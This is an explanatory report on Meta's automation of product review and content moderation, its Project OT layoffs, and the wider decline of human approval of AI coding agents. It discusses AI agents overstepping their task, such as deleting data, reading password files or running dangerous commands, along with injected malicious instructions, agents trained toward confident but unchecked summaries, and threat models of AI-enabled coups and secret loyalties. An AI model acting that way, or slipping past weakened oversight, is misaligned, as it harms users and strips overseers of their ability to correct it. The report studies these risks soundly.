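Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms for itself that it has met those requirements. People review a project only if it involves new risks or the team wants more advice. Meta audits the automated decisions, but most features no longer need a human reviewer's approval.

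Managers at General Electric had tried to take decisions away from the people making the product. Meta instead gave its engineers more discretion and took it from colleagues whose job was to raise objections.

Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and that people would still handle new or complex issues. The documents show that it was also considering automated reviews for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Both may be true, since even a sensitive product gets minor updates. But the AI system now relies on answers from product teams, which Meta judges partly on how quickly they launch. Loan officers who distorted the information behind a credit score had a similar incentive. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that some earlier self-assessments at Meta had become "box-checking exercises".

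Decisions about products and data in the European Union stayed with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland. EU law requires large platforms to police harmful content more strictly, which may be why Meta treated Europe differently.

### Half of reviews, and 90 per cent of some

Meta's software had long checked posts and passed doubtful ones to people, much as TikTok's does. By May 2025 Meta was reporting that large language models did better than people in some policy areas. It had also begun using the models to clear harmless posts from reviewers' queues.

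Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that had supplied moderators. Meta said it would introduce the new systems once they consistently outperformed its existing methods. It also said people would keep "a key role" in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

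In June the *Financial Times* reported that language models were already handling about half of the cases that Meta would otherwise have sent to a human reviewer. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, Meta planned to raise that share above 90 per cent for some types of content by the end of the year. This figure is a share of cases, but *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) presents it as a share of staff. The target is also separate from Meta's plan, a year earlier, to automate 90 per cent of product reviews.

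A 90 per cent cut in cases can reduce reviewers' work by less than 90 per cent. Suppose reviewers receive 100 cases, of which 90 take one minute each and 10 take five minutes each. If AI takes over the 90 easy cases, the reviewers still have 50 of their original 140 minutes of work, which is more than a third.

The first people to lose work were at outside companies whose contracts Meta did not renew, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta also cut some of its own moderation staff in its May layoffs, which were part of Project OT.

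### Project OT

In August 2026, Reuters revealed Meta's Project OT, short for Organization Transformation. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and his senior team drew up the plan at his Hawaii compound in January. AI agents would take over daily work done by thousands of employees, and smaller teams would supervise the agents. Planners considered shrinking some teams by as much as 60 per cent, in one round of cuts in May and another in November.

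Meta confirmed the 60 per cent figure but said the number came from scenarios for certain teams and that it never meant to cut the whole company by that much. The reductions included hiring freezes and the removal of poor performers as well as layoffs.

On the night of 19 May, Zuckerberg stopped planning for a second round of cuts in November, but Meta carried out much of the reorganization. The next day it laid off about 8,000 people, roughly a tenth of its staff, and that week it moved another 7,000 into AI work. TechSpot reports that some engineering units had shrunk by as much as 30 per cent by the end of May. By June, at least 11 units had replaced teams of 10 to 20 people with "pods" of three to five.

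Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind. Many employees were angry, partly because Meta was recording their keystrokes to train AI agents and they thought they were training their replacements. An internal post in April also warned that agents without enough supervision were causing disruption on a scale that people probably would not. Serious technical failures and security breaches were up 40 per cent on the year before.

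In a post in June, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, reported that changes to the code of the company's internal systems had risen 220 per cent in a year, while new or improved features had risen 36 per cent. The post can't have caused Zuckerberg's decision, which came earlier, but staff had been warning about reliability since March.

*Zuckerberg says Meta made 'mistakes' in AI workforce shift* (Paul and Babu) reports that Zuckerberg told staff in a June memo that creating new roles had let Meta shrink teams, knowing it could move some people back if it had made mistakes. Meta had promised to be more cautious with moderation, replacing people only once the AI did better than they did.

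### Fewer mistakes on average

Meta says its new moderation systems make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10 per cent more violations. In March it had reported that one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. It said other systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught.

These gains are plausible. A login from a new place, a changed password and an edited profile each look harmless, but together they suggest that someone has stolen the account. Software can check all three on every account, while a person reviewing only one of them may see nothing wrong.

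Employees gave the *Guardian* a different account of the results in November 2026. They said that the AI missed nuance, especially outside English, and removed posts that broke no rules, and that users now found it harder to get mistakes corrected (Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). One described "skeleton teams", some of which had at times lost half or two-thirds of their staff (*Guardian*, quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*).

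The employees' accounts and Meta's figures could both be accurate. The employees spoke anonymously, some may fear for their jobs, and people who handle complaints see more failures than successes. Their accounts are good evidence that serious mistakes happen, but not of how common they are. Meta's figures measure frequency, but its statement doesn't give the underlying error rates, the cases it tested or how it decided which answers were right.

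### What the average leaves out

Suppose Meta tests 1,000 decisions, 950 in widely used languages and 50 in rare ones, and human reviewers get 10 per cent of each group wrong, or 100 in all. If the AI gets 8 per cent of the first group and 22 per cent of the second wrong, it makes 76 plus 11 mistakes, or 87 in all. The AI then makes 13 per cent fewer mistakes overall than the human reviewers, but more than twice as many in the rare languages.

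These error rates are invented, but the risk is real because Meta's new systems cover far more languages. Meta says they work in languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Even a mediocre system may be an improvement in a language where nobody reviewed posts before, but it may not be if it replaces a fluent moderator. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* warns that weak moderation in poorer countries can let online abuse turn into violence offline, and a count of mistakes would not reflect that harm.

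An average can also hide difficult cases. Most spam is easy to recognize, so a system can do well overall while misreading satire or a slur that its targets use jokingly among themselves. Meta reports that mistakes fell by 60 per cent for sexual solicitation but by only 13 per cent overall, which suggests that the improvement is uneven. If the two tests are comparable, mistakes elsewhere must have fallen by less than 13 per cent.

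Software can also repeat one mistake many times, whereas human moderators are less likely to all make the same one. Someone at Meta once added a cartoon of Colombian police beating a man to a database of banned images, and the system then removed it whenever anyone posted it. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98 per cent won, yet Meta left the cartoon in the database until its Oversight Board took up the case, according to The Verge Today's *Meta facebook oversight board decisions automated image takedowns extremist groups*.

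An average also counts a deleted joke the same as a deleted business. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes Camille Hanson, who taught English from Portugal through accounts with nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, alleging fraud. She appealed, and a week later Meta refused and told her she could not ask for another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for human review of appeals.

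Meta replied that older tools had banned all five accounts the *New York Times* asked about. These cases are therefore poor evidence about the accuracy of the new systems, but they show what happens when an appeal fails and no person will look again. Meta's promise that people would keep "a key role" in such appeals doesn't guarantee that someone will read each one.

Meta trained its language models partly on people's decisions in appeals, according to heise online. If people decide fewer appeals, Meta will have fewer new examples of the models' mistakes to train them on.

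The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation, has welcomed parts of the change. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, thought the change could reduce wrongful removals and improve moderation in neglected languages. They also urged Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones, which would help show whether the employees are right.

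### YouTube in spring 2020

YouTube had already tried moderation with far fewer people. When Covid-19 kept many of its reviewers from working in March 2020, it let software remove more videos without waiting for a person to check them. YouTube's transparency reports give approximate figures for the quarters before and after the change took full effect:

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
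|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Users appealed against just under 3 per cent of removals in both quarters, but the share of appeals that succeeded doubled. Most users whose videos were wrongly removed may never have appealed, so there were probably more mistakes than reinstatements.

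The software was not the only cause. YouTube said that August that it had chosen to remove too much rather than too little, and had accepted lower accuracy on violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. Lockdowns may also have changed what people uploaded. YouTube assigned extra staff to appeals and generally did not penalize channels for videos that no person had reviewed. In September its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the *Financial Times* that the company was bringing back more human moderators.

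Today's language models understand context much better than YouTube's software did in 2020, so these figures can't predict Meta's error rate. They are better evidence for keeping people on appeals, because the software removed videos quickly and cheaply, but YouTube still needed people to find out which 161,000 to put back.

### The injury to moderators

The best reason to take people out of moderation is that the work makes some of them ill. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the job had caused post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. The settlement covered more than 10,000 current and former moderators and gave each at least $1,000.

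The most severe injuries on record are in Kenya, where moderators working for the contractor Sama watched murders, suicides and child abuse on Facebook. The *Guardian* reported in December 2024 that 144 of the 185 moderators suing Meta and Sama had volunteered for psychological assessment. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, diagnosed PTSD in all 144. It was severe or extremely severe in 81 per cent of cases, mostly at least a year after they had stopped work.

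Kanyanya made the diagnoses for a lawsuit, and the sickest moderators may have been the most likely to come forward. But even if none of the other 41 had PTSD, 78 per cent of the group did. Meta declined to discuss the medical reports during the case. It said it requires contractors to provide counselling and round-the-clock support, and that moderators can blur images or view them in black and white.

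Research also links the harm to the work. *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (Ruth Spence and colleagues, 2024) found moderate to severe psychological distress in more than a quarter of the moderators surveyed. Those who saw disturbing material more often were more distressed. The link was weaker among those with supportive colleagues, so better working conditions may reduce the harm, although a one-time survey can't prove cause.

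If AI can recognize a beheading video as well as a person can, making someone watch it is hard to defend. Meta said the work it would give to machines included repetitive reviews of graphic content. Heer cites the technology writer Charles Arthur, who has pointed out that critics condemn companies for traumatizing moderators, then complain about lost jobs and accountability when AI replaces them.

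But the injuries justify only some of Meta's changes. Reading Hanson's appeal against a fraud ban or checking a new feature for privacy risks would not have traumatized anyone. A company could let AI remove posts that clearly show beheadings and still pay people to hear appeals. The remaining reviewers may also see a higher proportion of disturbing borderline cases, and if so, they would need shorter shifts and more support.

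Cutting jobs doesn't treat the people whom the work has already injured. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that Meta ended a major contract in February 2026, leaving more than 1,000 data annotators in Kenya without work. Annotators label the examples that AI learns from, and some see the same kinds of material as moderators. A company that cares about these workers can reduce what they have to watch and also pay for their treatment after they leave.

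### What the documents show about motive

Launch speed is the best-documented reason for the change. NPR's documents describe the "instant decision" and the transfer of judgement to product teams. Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, wrote to staff that the aim was to "simplify decision-making". A faster review can be an efficiency gain if it finds the same problems, but if it misses some, Meta launches sooner and users bear part of the harm.

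Meta may also have wanted fewer internal objections, but this is an inference. A former executive told NPR that the change meant products would launch with less "scrutiny and opposition", which describes a likely effect rather than anyone's intention. The motive is plausible because Meta could have sped up reviews by setting deadlines or hiring more reviewers, but instead let product teams decide when to call in a reviewer. Messages in which managers complained about particular objections would be much better evidence.

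Meta told Reuters that Project OT was partly about cutting costs. The *Financial Times*' sources said that using AI for content moderation would save billions of dollars a year and help to pay for Meta's AI investments, but Meta denied that this was the reason for the change. Savings of $3 billion a year would cover only about 2 per cent of the $130 billion or more that Meta plans to spend on AI chips and infrastructure in 2026, but they would still be worth having, and Meta probably took them into account. Some of the savings may be real efficiency. But Meta also saves a reviewer's wages when nobody reads the appeal of a shop whose account it wrongly closed, and that shop loses its customers.

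Commentators suspect that Meta is replacing reviewers to show off its AI. Social Media Today described Meta's support tools as a "showcase" for AI that can replace human teams, and TechSpot reports that investors increasingly want to see what Meta's spending achieves. Meta also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, for moderation. Using its own model would be good advertising, but it might also save money or keep users' data inside the company. No published document shows that managers automated reviews to impress investors. Meta kept Project OT secret, so this motive explains it poorly, but a public announcement like the one in March could have helped impress investors.

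Meta most often gives accuracy as its reason, and its test results offer some support for this. It promised to replace its existing methods only after the AI had consistently done better. Its records could show whether it applied that standard to each language and type of content, or accepted a better average overall.

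## AI agents at work: how approval of each step is given up

Meta's Project OT depended on AI agents supervised by small teams of people. An AI agent is a model with tools that let it act, for example by running programs, opening files or sending messages. When a test fails, a chatbot can suggest a correction to the programmer, while a coding agent runs the test, finds the faulty file, changes it and runs the test again, using each result to choose the next step. Programmers adopted agents early, so most of the evidence on how people supervise them comes from coding.

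### Where a person can approve

A person can approve each action before the agent takes it, approve a plan and let the agent carry it out, or check only the finished work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how products handle this. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked before every action in its default mode at the time. Another agent, Devin, asks its user to approve a plan and later the finished code change. OpenAI's Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and asks only when an action would reach outside it.

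A person who approves each of an agent's actions is "in the loop", and one who only watches is "on the loop", but an agent that works overnight may have nobody watching until morning. Some products also give users little control. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users of ChatGPT's agent mode could not approve or deny its actions in its remote browser. In 5 of the 30 agents covered by *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), users could not easily step in once a task had started. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, and that a more capable agent need not be more autonomous.

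People who check only the result can miss what the agent did along the way. An agent that fixes a bug may also have read a file of passwords or deleted somebody's data, and the corrected code would look the same either way.

### How often people refuse

Users of coding agents approve nearly every single action they are asked about. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that, over one week, Amazon's coding agent asked permission before 15.8 per cent of its actions and got it 97.1 per cent of the time, so users refused fewer than five of every thousand actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also reports that users approved 97 per cent of single actions, but that they rejected 39 per cent of plans.

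Because most requests are harmless, a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task and answered the agent's requests for approval as they came. Partway through, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and the testers caught only six of those it let through.

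The testers had none of their own work at stake, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing human approval with its automated check. But the testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 per cent early in the session to about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests. Low stakes don't explain that decline, although the testers who reached fifty requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

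People did better in another experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). When the software asked them each time, they approved 40 per cent of the actions that went beyond the agent's task. In a randomized sample of 94 people, those who wrote permission rules in advance blocked a smaller share of these actions, by 25 percentage points, than those who answered each request.

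Knowing the danger doesn't seem to be enough to make people check each action either. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The figure was almost as high, at 61 per cent, among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code. It was 70 per cent among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, against 43 per cent among those who knew of none. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, so heavier use explains little of it. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, though people seldom overstate how careless they are.

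Even a user who reads every request carefully can't always tell what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py. It looks routine, but the user who approves it authorizes whatever the file contains.

The 39 per cent rejection rate suggests that people think harder about plans, but they may still adopt the agent's preferences. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 50 professional analysts studied a data set with a coding agent and recommended a policy. At four points, a coin flip decided which of two defensible methods the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that method 86 per cent of the time. Most later recalled their decisions accurately, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Only 15 per cent mentioned the agent when they explained their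 choices. The analysts made no mistake by agreeing, since both methods were defensible, but their approval added little independent judgement.

### What changes with experience

As people get used to an agent, they approve fewer of its steps and interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. Interruptions rose from 5 per cent of turns to about 9 per cent, where a turn is the agent's work between the user's instruction and its next stop. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, with beginners checking every step and experienced users watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

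That is probably true of some of them. But a turn without approvals can contain far more work, so there is more in it to interrupt. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction, which accounted for 32 per cent of interruptions. Another 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, and 34 per cent when it was about to run a risky command. Interruptions show that users care whether the job gets done properly, but they are weaker evidence that anyone would stop a dangerous command in time, since a deletion can finish before the user has read about it.

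By June 2026 a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off. On 14 August Anthropic made its automated check the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, and it later extended the change to most of its apps. Many users would now have to opt in to approve routine steps themselves.

Company rules may not record the change. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are a formality, an agent has more autonomy in practice than the firm's policy gives it. The bank or insurer might then believe it had real oversight when its oversight was only nominal.

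### The case that agents push people out

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this decline is built into how companies design agents. Its premise is that someone has to judge an agent's work while it is going on, because agents can do damaging and irreversible things and nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance.

The person who approves each step is usually the user, who is also trying to get a job done. The agent produces plans, reasoning and requests faster than anyone can read them, so users take shortcuts. Experienced developers treat the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assume code is correct because it passes its tests.

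Mitchell and colleagues also argue that with long use, people lose the skill they would need to step in. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that automation leaves operators least practised when they are most needed. They also cite studies of lost skills and weaker critical thinking among users of automated systems, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

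The last step in the paper's account is a feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to read, training will favour agents that produce summaries like that, and users will then have even less reason to look closely.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize as they happen. The second is that better explanations and logs will be enough. They partly agree, but argue that a tired person may not read an explanation and that no screen design can change an employer's productivity targets. The third is that well-aligned AI will need no supervision. They reply that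 nobody has shown this, and that training on human approval can't replace oversight if the approvals are careless.

The evidence is uneven. The results on single actions strongly support the claim about tired users, and the testers' decline within a session fits it well. The claim about lost skill rests largely on other kinds of work, such as essay writing, and on developers' own reports. Rising interruptions among experienced Claude Code users count somewhat against it. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and don't measure it. The automated check also poses a problem for their position, because if software catches far more dangerous commands than people do, a company may reasonably ask why it should spend money on restoring people's attention to that task.

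### Fatigue and speed

Fatigue, rather than a wish for control, explains much of why people stop approving each step. In the earlier cases of factories and call centres, managers took decisions away from other people, but here the person who gives up approval is often the one who was doing the approving. A Kiro user quoted by Giri and Raina wrote, "I am really tired of approving every single request." *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had let actions through automatically when the alternative was answering hundreds of requests in a session.

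Speed is another reason to give up approval of each step. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut stops for human approval roughly 200-fold by having a second agent review requests. It describes the productivity lost to waiting for people as large.

Employers do make some of these choices. Garner Health, an American company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, and Anthropic says this standardized how the company develops software. That fits the motive of uniformity better than fatigue. Software companies also decide how many pointless questions their agents ask, and a company that charges for usage benefits when agents run for hours. But none of this resembles McCormick's remark about weeding out bad men, and there is no sign that employers switched off approvals to weaken the programmers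 who gave them.

### Competition

A firm might want to keep approvals but drop them because its competitors have. Suppose an agent needs an hour of computing for a job, but stops thirty times for permission and waits two minutes each time. The job then takes two hours, while a rival without approvals finishes in one. If customers care about speed, the cautious firm loses business.

Whether approving each step is worth the delay depends on how much damage it prevents. Suppose one job in a thousand includes a command that would do $50,000 of damage, an average of $50 a job. People who catch 13.6 per cent of such commands save about $7 a job. If a job needs thirty approvals of twenty seconds each, they take ten minutes of a programmer's time, which will usually cost more than $7. A check that catches 89 per cent saves about $45. On these invented costs, replacing the person with this check is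 an efficiency gain. But if the command destroys customers' data, part of the damage falls on the customers, and competition rewards the firm for ignoring that part.

The evidence that competition forces firms to give up approving each step is weaker than the argument for it. Anthropic says that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25 per cent more proposed code changes. Those customers chose to adopt it, so they may already have been more productive or more ambitious. Meta's experience also suggests that more code does not bring a matching rise in features. Wu and colleagues found that developers who struggled more with supervising agents tended to feel more pressure to keep up with others, but did not find that this pressure made them approve carelessly.

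OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon all introduced automated reviewers within about eight months of 2026. They may have been copying one another or responding separately to the same complaints. They also compete on safety. Anthropic, for example, published a comparison in which its agent resisted hidden malicious instructions better than OpenAI's. In the vendors' announcements, no firm says it preferred to keep approvals but gave them up because a rival had. Such a statement would be the clearest evidence that competition drove the change.

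### Layoffs credited to AI and then reversed

If employers remove people mainly to impress investors, some should find that the technology can't do the work and have to hire again. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) cites the consultancy Forrester's finding that 55 per cent of employers regret laying people off for AI. Forrester also expects employers to quietly reverse half of these layoffs, by rehiring abroad or at much lower pay.

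The second figure is only a forecast, and it comes from a firm that sells advice on such decisions. Regret is also hard to interpret, because an employer may regret cutting too many jobs, handling the cuts badly or damaging morale. If the jobs do return at lower pay, the employer will have saved money even though the AI failed. That outcome is at least as consistent with wanting cheaper labour as with signalling.

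In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. The next year its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. Klarna was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it also had a reason to impress investors, but Siemiatkowski himself gave cost as the reason for relying on AI.

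Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 call-centre jobs in July 2025 after introducing an AI voice system. It reversed the decision in August, after the union objected that calls were increasing, and admitted that it had misjudged its needs. An honest mistake is a likelier explanation for the cuts than an attempt to impress the stock market, because 45 jobs is a tiny share of the bank's tens of thousands of staff.

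A reversal shows that an employer overestimated the technology, but to show that the employer was signalling to investors, we would need evidence that managers knew about the technology's limits or didn't care about them. Signalling also explains little about why companies stop requiring approval of each step, because investors rarely see a company's permission settings.

### People who can refuse

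People who approve each step can catch an AI agent's mistakes, but there is a reason to keep them in decisions even if the agent makes none. Leaders depend on others to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

Someone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians, who can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check. If AI systems could do these people's work and were loyal to whoever ran the institution, a small group could seize power without them. Some systems might also have secret loyalties that their developers had built in.

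*Gradual Disempowerment*, published the same year by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. It argues that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions would have less reason to respond to people's wishes, and competition would push even reluctant institutions to keep replacing people. Votes and laws would remain, but people would have less power to defend them.

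Drawing on company law, the legal scholar Fagan (2026) argues in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that owners give managers discretion because nobody can foresee everything that will happen. Where a decision can be calculated in advance, owners need that discretion less and could have a machine apply their rules. Fagan is concerned with efficiency and ownership, but a manager with no discretion also has no opportunity to object. He adds that no corporation today has eliminated managers' discretion, because circumstances keep changing in unforeseen ways.

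Evidence from ordinary workplaces gives the argument modest support. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people resisted dishonest instructions more than AI models did, and some naviHealth staff objected to denials of care. But Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches, and people who can refuse an instruction often don't, particularly when they would lose their jobs for it. Discretion can also allow bad conduct, as when officials obstruct an elected government or a loan officer turns applicants away because of their race.

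Developers can train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. Such systems might refuse more reliably than frightened employees do. But a model's refusals, unlike a soldier's, depend on the people who train it and control its settings. The protection would be strong only if leaders could not change those settings on their own and outsiders could check them.

### Slow adoption and liability

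Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect organizations to stay in control of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a new capability affects the world only after people have built products around it and organizations have changed how they work, which can take decades. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Firms also have commercial and legal reasons to avoid AI they can't control, since they bear the consequences of its failures, and regulators can strengthen those reasons. In their view, control doesn't require a person to approve every action. It can also come from audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access and automatic shutdowns, and they expect this kind of oversight to become a larger part of people's work.

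Programmers have adopted agents much faster than that suggests. Wu and colleagues cite surveys by the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, in which the share of developers using agents rose from 31 per cent in 2025 to 59 per cent in April 2026. The later survey was smaller, so the increase is approximate. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with signs of agent activity more than doubled after late 2025, and Claude Code's users now average 20 hours a week with it.

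Other fields had adopted agents more slowly than programming. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, programming accounted for nearly half of agents' actions, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Programmers can install an agent themselves and undo most of its mistakes, both of which are harder for a hospital.

The way companies replaced approvals also partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The companies added sandboxes, automated reviewers and lists of forbidden actions, and Anthropic gave large customers' administrators time to review the change before it applied to them. Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. However, the automated reviewers are AI models too, and Anthropic both sells the agent and supplies its reviewer.

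Liability takes effect much more slowly than a software update. Anthropic announced its new default a week before it took effect, while the lawsuit over UnitedHealth's use of nH Predict will probably take about four years to reach trial. A firm that fears such a case may act early, but it has less reason to if it expects years of delay.

Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether organizations will control their AI, while Kulveit and Davidson are also concerned with who controls the organizations. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about control, a company or ministry could keep every agent within its limits, pay for every mistake and still have far fewer employees who could say no to the person in charge.

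## What a human reviewer needs in order to change a decision

An organization can employ people who are entitled to refuse and still get almost no refusals. Oversight is nominal when a person formally approves decisions but lacks the time, information or authority to change them. It is meaningful when the person can understand, question and change a machine's decisions, and sometimes does change them. The last condition matters because a reviewer who never overrules a system that makes mistakes corrects none of them.

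*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions that a reviewer must meet to reduce the risk of harm. Causal power means that the reviewer can change what happens, which a reviewer with a broken stop button can't do. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the case and the system to recognize and correct a mistake. Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it out, an ability that someone who watches a fleet of self-driving cars all day may lose through boredom. Fitting intentions means wanting to prevent the harm. A racist who supervises university admissions software might have the other three and use them to mark down minority applicants.

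Suppose a city's software proposes to stop a tenant's housing benefit because she missed an interview. A hospital letter in her file shows she was having an operation that day. A reviewer who can't open the letter will see nothing wrong. One who reads it but has only an "approve" button can't act on it. Another may have the letter and the power to continue the payments, but be so tired after three hundred files that he approves the decision without reading the letter. A reviewer with none of these problems may still let the decision stand because his bonus depends on how many cases he closes. In each case, the tenant loses her benefit and the city's records show that a person approved the decision.

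Many mistakes can go uncorrected even when each condition usually holds. If each of the four conditions holds in 90 per cent of the cases that the software gets wrong, and the conditions fail independently, all four hold in only 66 per cent of those cases. About a third of the software's mistakes then go uncorrected.

Employers control much of what a reviewer needs to change a decision. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, tell organizations to check whether reviewers have expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection. Expertise and evidence help a reviewer recognize a mistake, and authority allows them to correct it. Time lets them pay attention, and protection from reprisal lets them change the decision without risking their job.

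Ordinary management rules can undermine a reviewer's good intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who has to invite the best applicants and also guard against unfair software, two duties that may conflict. They also warn that if reviewers must file a report whenever they overrule the system, some will let a bad decision stand because they doubt they could explain the change. Reviewers who lack power may also feel less responsible. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one.

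### Automation bias

People tend to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls automation bias. They may follow wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm.

Training in a task only partly protects people from bad advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms while seeing an AI's suggestion. The researchers had made the suggestion wrong in 12 of 40 cases. When it was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. A hospital would probably not keep a system that was wrong so often, so the experiment is better evidence of how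 strongly bad advice influences doctors than of how often it does so in practice.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, found a smaller effect. Medical experts first estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25 per cent, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times, 29 times from wrong to right and 38 times from right to wrong. The harmful switches were about 7 per cent of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so the rate when the AI was wrong must have been higher. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

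People can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, and found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Reviewers therefore need a way to distinguish good decisions from bad ones, because telling them to be more sceptical could make them overrule both.

Reviewers' confidence is not a reliable sign that they have caught the errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people who supervised a coding agent. They felt confident while missing defects that produced no error message, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault.

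One promising remedy is to have reviewers judge a case before they see the machine's judgement, as the committees at the Colombian bank BancaMia did in one arm of its trial. Darapaneni and colleagues also recommend training reviewers on cases where the system is known to be wrong. Both take time, and an organization that automated to save time may not want to spend it.

### Do people and AI decide better together?

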